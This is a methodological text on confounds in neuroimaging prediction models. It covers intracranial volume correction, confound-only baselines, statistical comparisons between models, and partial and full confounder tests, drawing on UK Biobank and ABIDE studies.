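Brzezinski-Rittner, Moqadam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intracranial volume* that the only question is how to correct for head size. They selected 5,647 women and 5,647 men from UK Biobank with almost identical ages and total intracranial volumes (TIVs). In unmatched samples, brain regions were generally larger in men. In the matched sample, the differences centred on zero, with some regions larger in men and others in women. Adding TIV as a variable in the statistical model, without matching, gave nearly the same pattern of sex differences (r = 0.99 across regions).

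Dividing each volume by TIV worked much worse (r = 0.60). Dividing cortical thickness by TIV was harmful because thickness barely depends on head size, so the division added head-size information.

Adjustment also made results more repeatable in a study of 888 people by Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2020), *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*. About 93% of the sex differences they found after adequate adjustment reappeared in a new sample, compared with 45% of those they found in the raw data.

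Even given these results, whether to adjust for TIV depends on the research question. In a study of sex differences, TIV is a mediator, because sex affects TIV, which affects regional volume. Matching on TIV compares men and women with equally large heads, which is the right comparison for asking whether their brains are organised differently. But men's brain regions are larger on average, and a researcher who wants to measure the whole difference should not adjust for TIV.

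Chen and colleagues recommend leaving TIV out when the question is instead whether grey matter density affects short-term memory. Their diagram has an arrow from TIV to grey matter but none from TIV to memory. If the diagram is right, TIV can't create a false link between grey matter and memory once the analysis adjusts for age and sex, and including it may only make the estimate less precise.

The recommendation depends on whether the diagram is right to omit the missing arrow. People with larger heads tend to score higher on fluid intelligence, and the same might be true of memory. If the reason is that larger heads hold more grey matter, the diagram is correct. But if childhood nutrition affects head growth and memory by separate routes, the analysis should adjust for TIV after all.

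Whether TIV is a nuisance also depends on age. Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues studied people in middle and old age, whose skulls had long stopped growing, and found that adjusting for TIV hardly changed their estimates of ageing. Children's heads are still growing, so removing TIV from a model that predicts their ages would remove some of the growth the model is supposed to detect. *Structural brain development between childhood and adulthood* found that adjusting for TIV can change the shape of the growth curves for brain regions, and reports no consensus on whether to adjust.

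### Grip strength and the Confound Continuum

In 2024, Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, in *Confounder control in biomedicine necessitates conceptual considerations beyond statistical evaluations*, showed how much can depend on this decision. They predicted the strength of people's hand grip from grey matter volume in UK Biobank, using a linear model. They then changed one thing at a time and tested each model on new people:

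| Change to the original model | Correlation with true grip strength | People in training / test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 22,276 / 5,570 |
| Functional connectivity instead of grey matter volume | 0.58 | 3,337 / 835 |
| Non-linear algorithm | 0.58 | 22,276 / 5,570 |
| Sex and age regressed out | 0.08 | 18,593 / 4,649 |

Regressing out sex and age means subtracting the part of each brain measurement that they predict. Doing this nearly eliminated the model's accuracy, whereas changing the measurements or the algorithm made little difference. The comparison of measurements is not quite fair, because the connectivity model was trained on far fewer people. In an earlier round of the analysis, a model using cortical thickness reached only 0.36, so the choice of measurement can matter a good deal too.

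That earlier round also separated the two confounds, age and sex. Regressing out age alone left the correlation at 0.63, but regressing out sex alone cut it to 0.20, so the original model had mostly been distinguishing men from women. A model given only age and sex reached 0.77, and adding grey matter volume didn't improve it.

A correlation of 0.08 in 4,649 people is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too weak for useful prediction. *Associations between grip strength, brain structure, and mental health* found widespread links between grip strength and grey matter in more than 40,000 UK Biobank participants. The two results are compatible because a sample that large can detect links too weak to predict anything about an individual.

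A model can measure something real without predicting better than age and sex do. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) describes results for fluid intelligence and neuroticism in which adding brain measurements to social and demographic information improves predictions little or not at all. One possible explanation is that life circumstances affect cognition by changing the brain. The brain would then be part of the mechanism, even though measuring it added little accuracy.

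To see which variables might need adjustment, Komeyer and colleagues correlated 130 candidates with grip strength. Nearly all of them correlated with it, so adjusting for every correlate would be unworkable. The strength of the correlation was also a poor guide. Weekly working hours correlated more strongly with grip strength than age did (about 0.25 versus 0.16 in absolute value), but correcting brain data for working hours makes little biological sense.

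They therefore propose the Confound Continuum, a grid whose vertical axis is the strength of the statistical association and whose horizontal axis is biological closeness. Biological closeness runs from having no biological link with the scan or target to sharing the same underlying biology. In their example, scan site is lowest on both axes and sex is highest. Working hours rank above age on statistical association but well below it on biological closeness.

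Komeyer and colleagues acknowledge that placing variables on the biological axis is a matter of judgement. They think the exact order is unlikely to matter and that the benefit comes from having to give reasons. A variable's position is also not a causal claim, because it combines the existence, direction and strength of any causal path. A confounder and a mediator can therefore have the same position, even though adjusting for them has different effects.

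A variable's close biological link to the target can be a reason to adjust for it or a reason to leave it alone. Komeyer and colleagues favour adjusting for age because it is biologically relevant to both grey matter and grip strength. But the more biology a variable shares with the target, the more biology the adjustment removes. For example, being male raises testosterone, which builds muscle and strengthens grip, so adjusting for sex removes some of the biology behind grip strength. Sex is probably the hardest variable to decide on, even though the grid puts it where the decision is supposed to be easy.

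A companion paper by Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, *Correct deconfounding enables causal machine learning for precision medicine and beyond*, uses a causal diagram instead. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the aim of the prediction and the causal claim behind it.
2. Turn the claim into a precise question, such as whether increasing a person's grey matter would strengthen their grip.
3. Draw the causes of the target, then the causes of those causes, until it is clear which variables would block every non-causal path between scan and target.
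4. Find a substitute for any of these variables that the study didn't measure.
5. Adjust only for those that also correlate with the data.

Their diagram had ten non-causal paths, and adjusting for age and sex hormones would block them all. Hormone levels weren't available, so they used sex instead. TIV appears in the diagram as an influence on grey matter but isn't in the final adjustment set, and working hours aren't in the diagram. The diagram still depends on judgement, but a critic can at least point to the arrow they disagree with.

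### How the purpose changes the answer

These are reasonable starting points for three common uses of a model:

| Variable | Explaining a mechanism | Diagnosing in one clinic | Deploying across scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and bias field | Nuisance | Nuisance, since a repair or upgrade could change them | Nuisance, and the first thing to check |
| Head movement | Nuisance if the claim is about tissue | Keep if future patients will move as much | Nuisance if scanners differ in how movement affects the image |
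| TIV | Depends on the causal diagram | Keep if it improves the diagnosis | Keep if it helps, but measure it the same way everywhere |
| Age and sex | Usually adjust | Give them to the model openly | Check that the new patients have a similar mix |

A clinic could expect the grip-strength model to reach an accuracy of 0.64 if its patients resembled the people in UK Biobank, but it wouldn't need the scan, because age and sex predict grip strength better. For a researcher who wants to know whether grey matter affects grip strength, the relevant figure is 0.08, provided the causal diagram is right.

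### Writing the decision down first

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing which variables to adjust for. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of structural MRI studies that found 37 different adjustment variables across 68 statistical models. Individual models used from none to 14, and the studies seldom explained why. Someone who has already seen both 0.64 and 0.08 will find it easy, even in good faith, to think of reasons why sex is part of the biology.

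The team should therefore write down its decision, with a date, before anyone sees the results. The record should state the claim in one sentence, then give each variable's place in the causal diagram and the reason for it. It should also say which result would count against the model. For the ADHD model, it might read:

- **Claim:** The model detects differences in cortical thickness between children with and without ADHD.
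- **Movement:** ADHD may cause movement, and movement blurs the scan. The claim is about tissue, so movement is a nuisance.
- **TIV:** We don't know whether ADHD affects head growth. The main analysis will adjust for TIV, and we will also report the result without adjustment.
- **Failure:** The claim fails if the model cannot distinguish children with ADHD from other children who moved equally little.

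## Predicting the target from the confounds alone

Once a team has measured the confounds and decided which ones are nuisances, the easiest check is to predict the target from those variables without any brain measurements. This confound-only baseline takes minutes to run. Comparing it with the brain model requires only that model's predictions, so the check also works on a commercial model whose inner workings are secret.

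### Building the baseline

1. Fix the list of confounds before looking at any results. For a structural scan, start with noise (NCR), bias field (ICR), overall quality (SIQR) and TIV.
2. Fit a linear model, or a logistic model if the target is a yes-or-no diagnosis, with light regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights.
3. Use the same people, cross-validation folds and accuracy measure as for the brain model.
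4. Add head movement, then site, and record the accuracy after each addition.
5. Fit a non-linear model to the same variables.
6. Fit one model with age and sex alone, and another with age, sex and the other confounds.
7. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the brain model and each baseline, with an interval around it.

For a diagnosis, the starting model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × NCR + b₂ × ICR + b₃ × SIQR + b₄ × TIV

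Here p is the predicted probability that the person is a patient. The researcher first rescales each confound to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using only the training folds. For a numerical target, the right-hand side predicts y directly.

Regularisation helps because the quality measures overlap. The SIQR, for example, includes the noise grade. If two inputs are nearly identical, weights of 10 and −9 give almost the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the larger weights magnify any small difference between the inputs. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, minimises the prediction error plus λ × Σb², where Σb² is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 181 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the penalty favours the second. The researcher picks λ by cross-validation within the training folds.

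Accuracy depends on who is in the test set, so the researcher has to leave anyone without a movement score out of both models' results. The comparison is harder when another team trained the brain model on data that aren't available, because the researcher then has to cross-validate the baseline within the test dataset. This favours the baseline, because it learns how the confounds relate to the target in the test population, while the brain model learned from a different population.

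Site can be a very strong predictor, so it needs care. If one hospital scanned 80 patients and 20 volunteers and another scanned 20 patients and 80 volunteers, a baseline that predicts who is a patient from the hospital alone is right 80% of the time. If the researcher holds out whole sites for testing, the site variable is useless because the test sites never appear in the training data.

A strong result for site is also hard to interpret. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) gave its models of the ABCD children the identity of the scanner, along with demographic and movement variables. Scanner identity had the highest importance score among these variables. The paper acknowledges that the score can depend on how many columns encode the variable, and that it can't separate the effects of the machine from differences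 between the people who live near each site.

The linear model comes first because it has few weights to estimate, so it works in small samples. Its weights also show which confound is responsible for the accuracy. A flexible model may do badly in a sample of 100 because it has too little data, which could make the confounds look harmless. But a linear model misses curved relationships, thresholds and interactions (where the effect of one confound depends on another). A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can pick up all three. Adding squared terms and a few interactions to the linear model is a simpler alternative for small samples.

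The versions with age and sex help explain where the accuracy comes from. If a disease is more common in men, TIV will predict it to some extent because men have larger heads. Adding TIV to a model that already includes age and sex should then barely improve it. Age and sex alone can also be hard to beat, as they were in the grip-strength study by Komeyer and colleagues.

### Comparing the baseline with the brain model

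The quantity of interest is the difference in accuracy, A:

Δ = A(brain model) − A(baseline)

A paired bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The researcher keeps each person's prediction from both models, made when that person was in the test fold. For a sample of 400, the computer draws 400 people at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates both accuracies and their difference for the people drawn, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these differences. If the sample contains siblings, the computer should draw whole families rather than individuals.

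The pairing matters because some people are hard for both models to predict, and a sample that happens to contain many of them lowers both accuracies. Comparing two separate intervals ignores this. The intervals can also overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant.

Alternatively, the researcher can use a permutation test. The researcher randomly swaps or keeps the two models' predictions for each person, recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats this many times. If the models are equally good, swapping should make no systematic difference. The p-value is the proportion of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the original one. For AUCs, the researcher should first convert each model's scores to ranks within each test fold, because the two models may use different scales.

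Shuffling the target values shows what accuracy a model achieves by chance. Chyzhyk and colleagues used 20,000 shuffled test folds to estimate this. Shuffling doesn't show whether the brain model is more accurate than the baseline, because a brain model with a p-value of 0.03 and a baseline with a p-value of 0.08 may be almost equally accurate.

### Four possible results

Suppose a brain model distinguishes 200 patients from 200 volunteers with an AUC of 0.80 and a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.84. The table gives four possible results for the baseline. The intervals come from a standard approximation, with the sampling errors of the two AUCs assumed to correlate at 0.3.

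| Baseline result | Baseline AUC | Brain model minus baseline | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) | A simple combination of these confounds can't explain the accuracy |
| Well below the brain model | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.70) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | The confounds, as measured, could supply some of the accuracy but not all of it |
| Equal | 0.79 (0.75 to 0.83) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) | The confounds could supply all of the accuracy, and there is no evidence yet that the scan adds anything |
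| Above the brain model | 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) | −0.08 (−0.13 to −0.03) | Anyone who only wants a prediction should use the confounds |

The confidence intervals matter as much as the AUCs. With 40 patients and 40 volunteers, a baseline AUC of 0.50 would have an interval of about 0.37 to 0.63. The confounds could then be useless or moderately good predictors, so a result "not significantly better than chance" would be weak reassurance.

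The first three results come from Chyzhyk and colleagues, who predicted age or fluid intelligence from functional connectivity, then from a single confound. The table shows mean absolute errors, so lower is better. CamCAN is a British study of ageing with participants aged 18 to 88, and the UK Biobank participants were aged 40 to 70.

| Dataset and target | Confound | Error of brain model | Error of confound alone | Error of confound with shuffled targets |
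|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, age | Head movement | 4.82 years | 6.24 years | 6.29 years |
| CamCAN, age | Head movement | 6.17 years | 13.74 years | 15.22 years |
| CamCAN, fluid intelligence | Age | 4.10 points | 4.03 points | 5.70 points |

In UK Biobank, head movement was almost useless for predicting age, although the two were clearly associated (p < 0.00001) among 9,302 people. A sample that large can reveal an association too weak to improve predictions noticeably. In CamCAN, movement predicted age better than chance, but the brain model's error was less than half the error from movement alone.

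Fluid intelligence is the worrying case because age alone predicted people's scores about as well as 2,016 connectivity values did. Functional connectivity also predicts age, so the brain model might simply have been estimating age, though the baseline can't confirm this.

### Age, gender and head size against functional MRI

In the fourth result, which comes from the largest of these comparisons, a baseline outperformed the brain models. *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* (Omidvarnia, Sasse and colleagues, 2024) used data from 20,000 unrelated UK Biobank participants with no diagnosed psychiatric, neurological or cerebrovascular disease. The study predicted test scores for fluid intelligence, processing speed, visual memory and numeric memory.

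The brain data came from six-minute functional scans taken at rest. The team calculated nine features in each of 400 brain regions. Five described functional connectivity, for example how closely a region's signal matched the signals around it. The other four described temporal complexity, meaning how irregular the signal was over time. They trained a separate model on each feature and compared four scenarios:

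- the functional MRI feature alone, with no adjustment for age, gender or TIV
- the functional MRI feature after removing the effects of age, gender and TIV
- the functional MRI feature combined with age, gender and TIV
- age, gender and TIV alone

They repeated the analysis at 78 sample sizes, from 100 people to 20,000, using five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. They measured accuracy as the rank correlation between true and predicted scores.

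Age, gender and TIV alone gave the most accurate predictions at every sample size. Their accuracy levelled off before the sample reached 500 people, whereas the models using functional MRI needed roughly 2,000. This is expected, since a model with three inputs has far less to learn than one with 400. Comparing the two in a small sample therefore exaggerates the advantage of the three-variable model. But that model was still ahead with 20,000 people, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. Changing the map of brain regions or the type of linear model made little difference.

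None of the correlations with test scores reached 0.35, even in the full sample. After the team removed the effects of age, gender and TIV, the best feature predicted fluid intelligence with a correlation of 0.14. Combining functional MRI with these three variables raised the best correlation to 0.23.

Omidvarnia and colleagues conclude that functional MRI still adds useful information. The correlation of 0.14 that remained after adjustment supports this. The combined models are weaker evidence, because they did better than functional MRI alone but worse than the three variables alone, which is the right comparison. One likely reason is that ridge regression penalised the three useful inputs and the 400 weak ones alike. A fairer way to test whether a scan adds anything, instead of pooling all the inputs, is to train the brain model first and then add its single prediction to the baseline,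 using predictions for people who weren't in its training data.

The team also tried to predict whether people had eaten fish the day before the scan, which should have nothing to do with brain function. Predictions stayed at chance in every scenario and at every sample size. Testing a target like this is a good way to catch leakage, where information about the test set gets into the training, because leakage can make even a meaningless target look predictable. But it doesn't rule out confounding in other targets, because age, gender and TIV didn't predict fish consumption either, so the brain models had no confound to exploit.

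The study's baseline also can't show how much head size matters, because it combines TIV with two demographic variables. Age probably accounts for much of the accuracy for processing speed, and the effects of gender and TIV are hard to separate. Results for two other targets show how much the choice of variables matters. Age and TIV together identified gender with more than 85% accuracy. Nearly all of that accuracy must have come from TIV, because the samples contained equal numbers of men and women and age is a poor predictor of gender. Gender and TIV predicted age with a correlation of only 0.2, while the best functional MRI features reached about 0.5.

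Isolating the effect of head size would require three baselines: total intracranial volume (TIV) alone, age and gender alone, and all three variables together. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* examined TIV separately, using a statistical test instead of a baseline, and found that it partly biased most of the predictions but fully explained none.

The baseline also left out image quality. Omidvarnia and colleagues tested whether leaving out noisy brain regions changed the accuracy, and found that the number of regions mattered more than how noisy they were. But they identified the noisy regions from an average over all participants. That average shows which parts of the brain are hard to image, but it doesn't show whether people with noisier scans get different predictions.

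They cite a similar result from the ADHD-200 Global Competition, a contest to diagnose ADHD from brain scans. Site, age, gender, handedness and IQ classified people better than a range of functional MRI features did.

### Predicting autism from head movement

Movement is the obvious confound to check in a model of autism. Abraham, Milham and colleagues (2016) tested it with an unusually thorough baseline in *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data*. They used ABIDE, a collection of functional scans of autistic people and comparison volunteers that 17 sites gathered without coordinating their methods. Their best brain model, based on functional connectivity, classified 871 people with about 67% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for chance.

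For the baseline, they used the head movement estimates from each functional scan. An average such as framewise displacement loses the pattern of movement, so they calculated 56 descriptors for each person. These included how strongly each movement depended on the previous ones, how lopsided the distribution was and how much of the movement was fast or slow. They tried several types of classifier, including random forests, and reported the best.

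| Method of testing | Brain model | Movement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test sets drawn from the same sites | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| Whole sites held out for testing | 66.8% | 52.8% |

Predictions from movement alone were at chance in both tests and in four smaller, more uniform subsets of the data. Reporting the best of many attempts tends to inflate accuracy, which makes this chance-level result more convincing. Accuracy on held-out sites varied a lot across folds (standard deviation 8.2 percentage points), but the average was still 14 points below the brain model's.

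The result applies only to the scans that passed inspection. The team excluded 241 of the 1,112 people in ABIDE because their scans had problems such as large movements or incomplete coverage of the brain, or because their personal data were inadequate. The same baseline might well have beaten chance in the full dataset. The result is also compatible with autistic people moving more on average, because a real difference between averages can be too small or inconsistent to classify individuals. *Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites* reports that autistic participants moved more at most sites in ABIDE-II, a later collection. The difference in average displacement ranged from almost nothing to more than 0.1 mm.

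A baseline can also use the same kind of algorithm as the brain model. *Pretraining for Large-Scale Functional Connectome Fingerprinting Supports Generalization and Transfer Learning* describes a neural network that recognises individuals from their functional connectivity. Because people might move in distinctive ways, the researchers also trained a model on the average and spread of each person's head position and its rate of change. This model identified the correct person for only 3.72% of the samples from days left out of training (95% interval 3.41% to 4.05%).

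That was significantly better than chance, so movement contains a little information about identity, but it was significantly worse than the original network. The researchers compared the two models with an exact binomial test, which counts only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, those cases would split about evenly. This test is a simple alternative to the bootstrap when each prediction is either right or wrong.

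### Treating the confounds as another type of brain feature

Studies that compare many kinds of brain measurement can include the confounds as one more set of predictors. In *Multimodal neuroimaging data boosts the prediction of multifaceted cognition*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in three American datasets, with 593 children and young people, 796 young adults, and 700 middle-aged and older adults. They predicted 21 measures of cognition, emotion and personality from up to 33 types of brain feature.

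Their confound model had eight inputs: age, age squared, gender, the interactions of gender with age and with age squared, handedness, brain size and TIV. The squared term and interactions let a linear model fit some curved relationships with age, including ones that differ between men and women. The confound model used the same regularised linear algorithm and cross-validation folds as the brain models. The team then combined the predictions from different feature types and looked for the smallest set of feature types that predicted about as well as the best combination.

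The confounds were useful only for some targets that the models predicted poorly, such as loneliness, emotional support and agreeableness. For total cognition, the best-predicted target in the youngest and oldest groups, the smallest adequate sets consisted of brain features. These sets predicted it with moderate accuracy, with correlations of 0.34 in the youngest group and 0.53 in the oldest.

Omidvarnia and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but Wu and colleagues used more kinds of scan, including scans taken during mental tasks, and a broader measure of cognition. They also removed the effects of the confounds from the brain features beforehand, so the brain features' success is less likely to come from age or head size. But a feature type left out of the smallest adequate set could still carry information that other features also carry. The eight confounds didn't include noise, bias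 field or movement, so the study didn't test whether those could predict cognition.

Wu and colleagues compared models with the corrected resampled t test, which is useful when a study repeats cross-validation many times. Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 differences in accuracy, but they aren't independent, because the training sets overlap heavily. The test allows for this by increasing the standard error:

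t = d̄ / √((1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s² is the variance of the differences and J is the number of differences. With J = 100 and a test set one-ninth the size of the training set, the standard error is about 3.5 times as large as in an ordinary t test. Without the correction, a trivial advantage over the baseline could look highly significant.

### Why an equal baseline does not prove reliance

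Suppose total intracranial volume (TIV) correlates at 0.4 with a memory score. A brain model's predictions also correlate at 0.4 with the score, but not with TIV. A baseline that predicts memory from TIV alone is as accurate as the brain model, yet the model can't just be measuring head size, because its predictions would then correlate with TIV. The baseline and the model each explain 16% of the variation in memory scores. Because their predictions are uncorrelated, together they explain 32%, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.32, or about 0.57.

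If the model had only been measuring TIV, combining the two would have left the correlation at 0.4. Each model's accuracy on its own is the same in both situations, so a researcher has to look at the predictions to tell which one applies. This is also necessary when the baseline is more accurate than the brain model, because the brain model could still contain different information.

A brain model can rely on confounds even when it predicts the target much better than they do alone. The mixed model in the earlier example beat movement alone by more than 10 percentage points, yet it still labelled everyone who moved as a patient.

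### Why a baseline at chance does not clear a model

A linear baseline can miss a confound completely if the relationship is U-shaped. Suppose an illness is more common in people with unusually small or unusually large heads:

| Head size | Patients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 60 |
| Large | 40 | 20 |

The average head size can be the same in both groups, and ranking people by head size gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. But the rule "anyone with a small or large head is a patient" correctly classifies 80 patients and 60 volunteers, which is 70% of the sample. A neural network could learn that rule from the images. A random forest, or a model with a squared term for total intracranial volume (TIV), would reveal the problem.

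Chyzhyk and colleagues point out that children and older people both move more than young adults. In a sample covering all ages, even a flexible baseline might be unable to predict age from movement, because someone who moved a lot could be very young or very old. An image model could combine motion blur with other clues, such as head size, that distinguish children from older people. Movement could then contribute to the model's accuracy even though movement alone barely predicts age.

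Interactions with site can hide a confound in the same way. In ABIDE-II, the signal-to-noise ratio was higher in autistic participants at some sites and lower at others. For example, two sites might each have 50 patients and 50 volunteers. At one site, 35 of the patients and 15 of the volunteers have noisy scans, and at the other the numbers are reversed. Overall, half the patients and half the volunteers have noisy scans, so noise alone doesn't predict diagnosis. Adding site as a separate variable doesn't help, because both sites have equal numbers of patients. But a model that can use noise differently at each site can be right 70% of the time. To detect this, the baseline needs a term for noise multiplied by site.

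Brain models can often predict the scanning site from the image. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shrank brain scans to 12 voxels along each side, which destroys almost all the anatomical detail, and predicted site, sex and age from them without a neural network. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.95 for site and 0.33 for sex. R² for age was 0.07. A heavily shrunken scan is a useful addition to the confound-only baseline because it can capture broad patterns of brightness that a single bias-field grade misses. It still contains head size and the rough shape of the brain, though, so it isn't a pure measure of confounds.

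Even a flexible baseline is limited by the confound measurements it uses. For instance, framewise displacement can miss movement during the structural scan, while the brain model can still use the resulting blur in the image to make its predictions.

A model may also use a variable that doesn't predict the target on its own. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, but it also tends to be larger in people with larger heads, so the same volume can be normal in a small head and a sign of shrinkage in a large one. If patients and volunteers have equally large heads on average, a baseline that uses only total intracranial volume (TIV) will be at chance. A good model would still use TIV to judge whether each hippocampus is smaller than expected for that head size, which makes the model a better measure of the disease.

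The baseline also gave misleading results in simulations by Chyzhyk and colleagues. Given these problems, researchers should treat it as a way to decide which confounds to investigate further.

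## Testing whether the predictions depend on the confounds

A confound-only baseline doesn't use the brain model's predictions, so it can't show whether they depend on a confound. To test that, a researcher needs three values for each person: the true target y, the confound c, and the prediction ŷ that the model made when the person was in the test set. With these values, the researcher can divide up the model's accuracy and run the partial and full confounder tests without the scans or the model itself.

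### Dividing up the explained variance

The method of Dinga and colleagues uses three regressions that predict the target: one from the confounds, one from the model's predictions, and one from both. Suppose these give R² values of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. The explained variance then has three parts:

- **Unique to the model:** 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05
- **Unique to the confounds:** 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03
- **Shared:** 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.15 = 0.07

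The model explains 12% of the variation in the target, but the confounds could account for more than half of that. If a clinic already records the confounds, adding the scan would explain only another 5% of the variation.

The shared part does not by itself show that the model uses the confounds. Applying the method to the three imaginary models of 100 patients and 100 volunteers, with diagnosis coded as 0 or 1, gives:

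| Model | Unique to the model | Unique to movement | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur-driven | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Movement-blind | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The shared part is 0.19 in every row, even though the movement-blind model does not use movement. Movement explains 19% of the variation in diagnosis, and a model can capture that share from either blur or the illness.

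A shared part of zero is more informative. In the earlier memory example, TIV and the predictions each explained 16% of the variation in scores and together explained 32%, so they shared none of it. The model's accuracy therefore can't come from a linear relationship with head size.

The shared part can be negative. In the earlier hippocampus example, suppose head size explains none of the variation in an Alzheimer's diagnosis, predictions from hippocampal volume explain 12%, and the two together explain 20%. The shared part is then −8%, because the model did not adjust for head size.

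The part unique to the model could come from an unmeasured confound, or from a curved relationship that a linear regression missed, rather than from biology. The regressions also rescale the predictions, so overestimating everyone's age by 20 years doesn't affect the result. The method measures how much information the predictions contain, which may be more than a user gets from the raw output.

When age is one of the variables, much of the variation they explain is often shared. *Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition* explained people's fluid cognition using their actual age, a brain-based measure of age and a brain-based prediction of cognition. Together these explained 38.5% of the variation on average. In the best-performing models, the largest portion was shared between actual age and the brain-based measures. The brain-based prediction of cognition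 added at most 11.8 percentage points of its own.

For a diagnosis, logistic regressions replace the linear ones, and deviance replaces variance. Deviance is −2 times the log-likelihood, so it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the true diagnoses. The equivalent of R² is:

pseudo-R² = 1 − deviance of the model / deviance with no predictors

*Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension* (Priya, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) used this version on heart scans of 42 patients and 40 comparison participants. Of the confounds examined, age explained the most deviance, but the models' predictions explained a large portion of it that the confounds did not. The improvement had a p-value of 0.0099 for every combination of model and confound. That is 1/101, the lowest value possible with 100 permutations, so we can't tell from the p-values which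 models added the most.

### What the two confounder tests compare

If a model doesn't follow a confound except through the target, and all the relationships are linear, the variance its predictions share with the confound should be roughly:

expected R²(ŷ, c) = R²(y, c) × R²(y, ŷ)

With the R² values of 0.10 and 0.12 from the first example, this is 0.012. But with only one confound, a combined R² of 0.15 requires the predictions to share at least 22% of their variance with it. The shared part of 0.07 was ambiguous, but this comparison shows that the predictions are more strongly related to the confound than the target can explain.

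The partial confounder test makes the same comparison without assuming that the relationships are linear. The full confounder test reverses the roles of confound and target. Because of this, a low p-value is bad news in the partial test and good news in the full test:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Low p-value | High p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Among people with the same target value, predictions are unrelated to the confound | The predictions follow the confound | No evidence that they do |
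| Full | Among people with the same confound value, predictions are unrelated to the target | The model predicts something beyond this confound | No evidence that it does |

The Python package that runs both tests, mlconfound, makes them easier to confuse. Its *Documentation* also lists a "generalization test", which is the partial test under another name. It is used for a variable that the model should follow, such as a second measure of the same symptoms, so a low p-value is desirable. Reports should therefore state the null hypothesis in words instead of saying that a model "passed".

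The full test corresponds to the variance that only the model explains. The partial test has no counterpart in the three-part division, which divides variation in the target, not in the predictions, so it is worth doing both analyses.

A significant partial test also doesn't prove that the model uses an artefact. A model that predicts memory from brain shrinkage will probably give lower predictions to older people, even among people with equal memory scores. Its predictions correlate with age because of real anatomy. Whether that counts against the model depends on what the team decided about age beforehand.

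### The conditional permutation, step by step

An ordinary permutation test would shuffle the confound values among all the participants. This destroys the confound's relationship with the predictions, but also its relationship with the target. Even a perfect model could then look confounded, because its predictions would follow the confound more closely in the real data than in the shuffled data. Spisak uses a conditional permutation instead, which preserves the relationship between confound and target:

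1. Estimate how the confound depends on the target. For a numerical confound, fit c = α + βf(y) + e, where f is a smooth curve and e is normally distributed error. For a categorical confound, such as site, use multinomial logistic regression, which gives the probability of each category.
2. Divide the participants into random pairs, and decide at random whether each pair swaps confound values. Swaps that fit the relationship from step 1 are more likely.
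3. Repeat step 2 with new pairs, 50 times by default, to produce one shuffled copy of the confound.
4. Calculate R² between the predictions and the shuffled copy.
5. Make 1,000 or more copies. The p-value is the proportion whose R² is at least as large as the real one.

The odds of a swap between persons i and j are:

odds = (p_ij × p_ji) / (p_ii × p_jj)

Here p_ij is the probability, or probability density, of person j's confound value among people with person i's target value. In the imaginary sample, 50% of patients and 10% of volunteers moved. For a patient who moved and a volunteer who kept still, the odds of swapping values are (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9) = 1/9, so they swap 10% of the time. A patient who kept still and a volunteer who moved swap 90% of the time. These rates keep the proportion of patients who moved close to half. Two patients swap 50% of the time, since exchanging their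 values doesn't affect the relationship with diagnosis.

For a numerical confound, the formula simplifies to:

log odds = −(c_i − c_j) × (μ_i − μ_j) / σ²

μ is the confound value that the curve predicts for each person, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. If a large-headed person with a high test score meets a small-headed person with a low one, and larger heads go with higher scores, the log odds are negative and a swap is unlikely.

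The full test works the same way, except that it shuffles the target, given the confound, and calculates R² between the predictions and the target. The table shows both comparisons for the three imaginary models. The shuffled values are approximate averages.

| Model | R² with movement: real vs. shuffled | R² with diagnosis: real vs. shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Blur-driven | 1.00 vs. 0.04 | 0.19 vs. 0.19 |
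| Movement-blind | 0.19 vs. 0.19 | 1.00 vs. 0.04 |
| Mixed | 0.44 vs. 0.07 | 0.37 vs. 0.08 |

Only the partial test is significant for the blur-driven model, only the full test for the movement-blind model, and both for the mixed model.

The test needs only the model's finished predictions, which stay fixed, so nobody has to retrain the model. Retraining a large model 1,000 times could be impractical, and two earlier methods that Spisak reviews required some retraining. A researcher can also repeat the test without retraining when a new dataset includes a confound that the original study never measured.

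### Why a partial correlation gives false alarms

A partial correlation seems to be a simpler way to do the same thing. It regresses both the predictions and the confound on the target, using linear regression, then correlates the residuals. This works if the relationships are linear and the errors are normally distributed.

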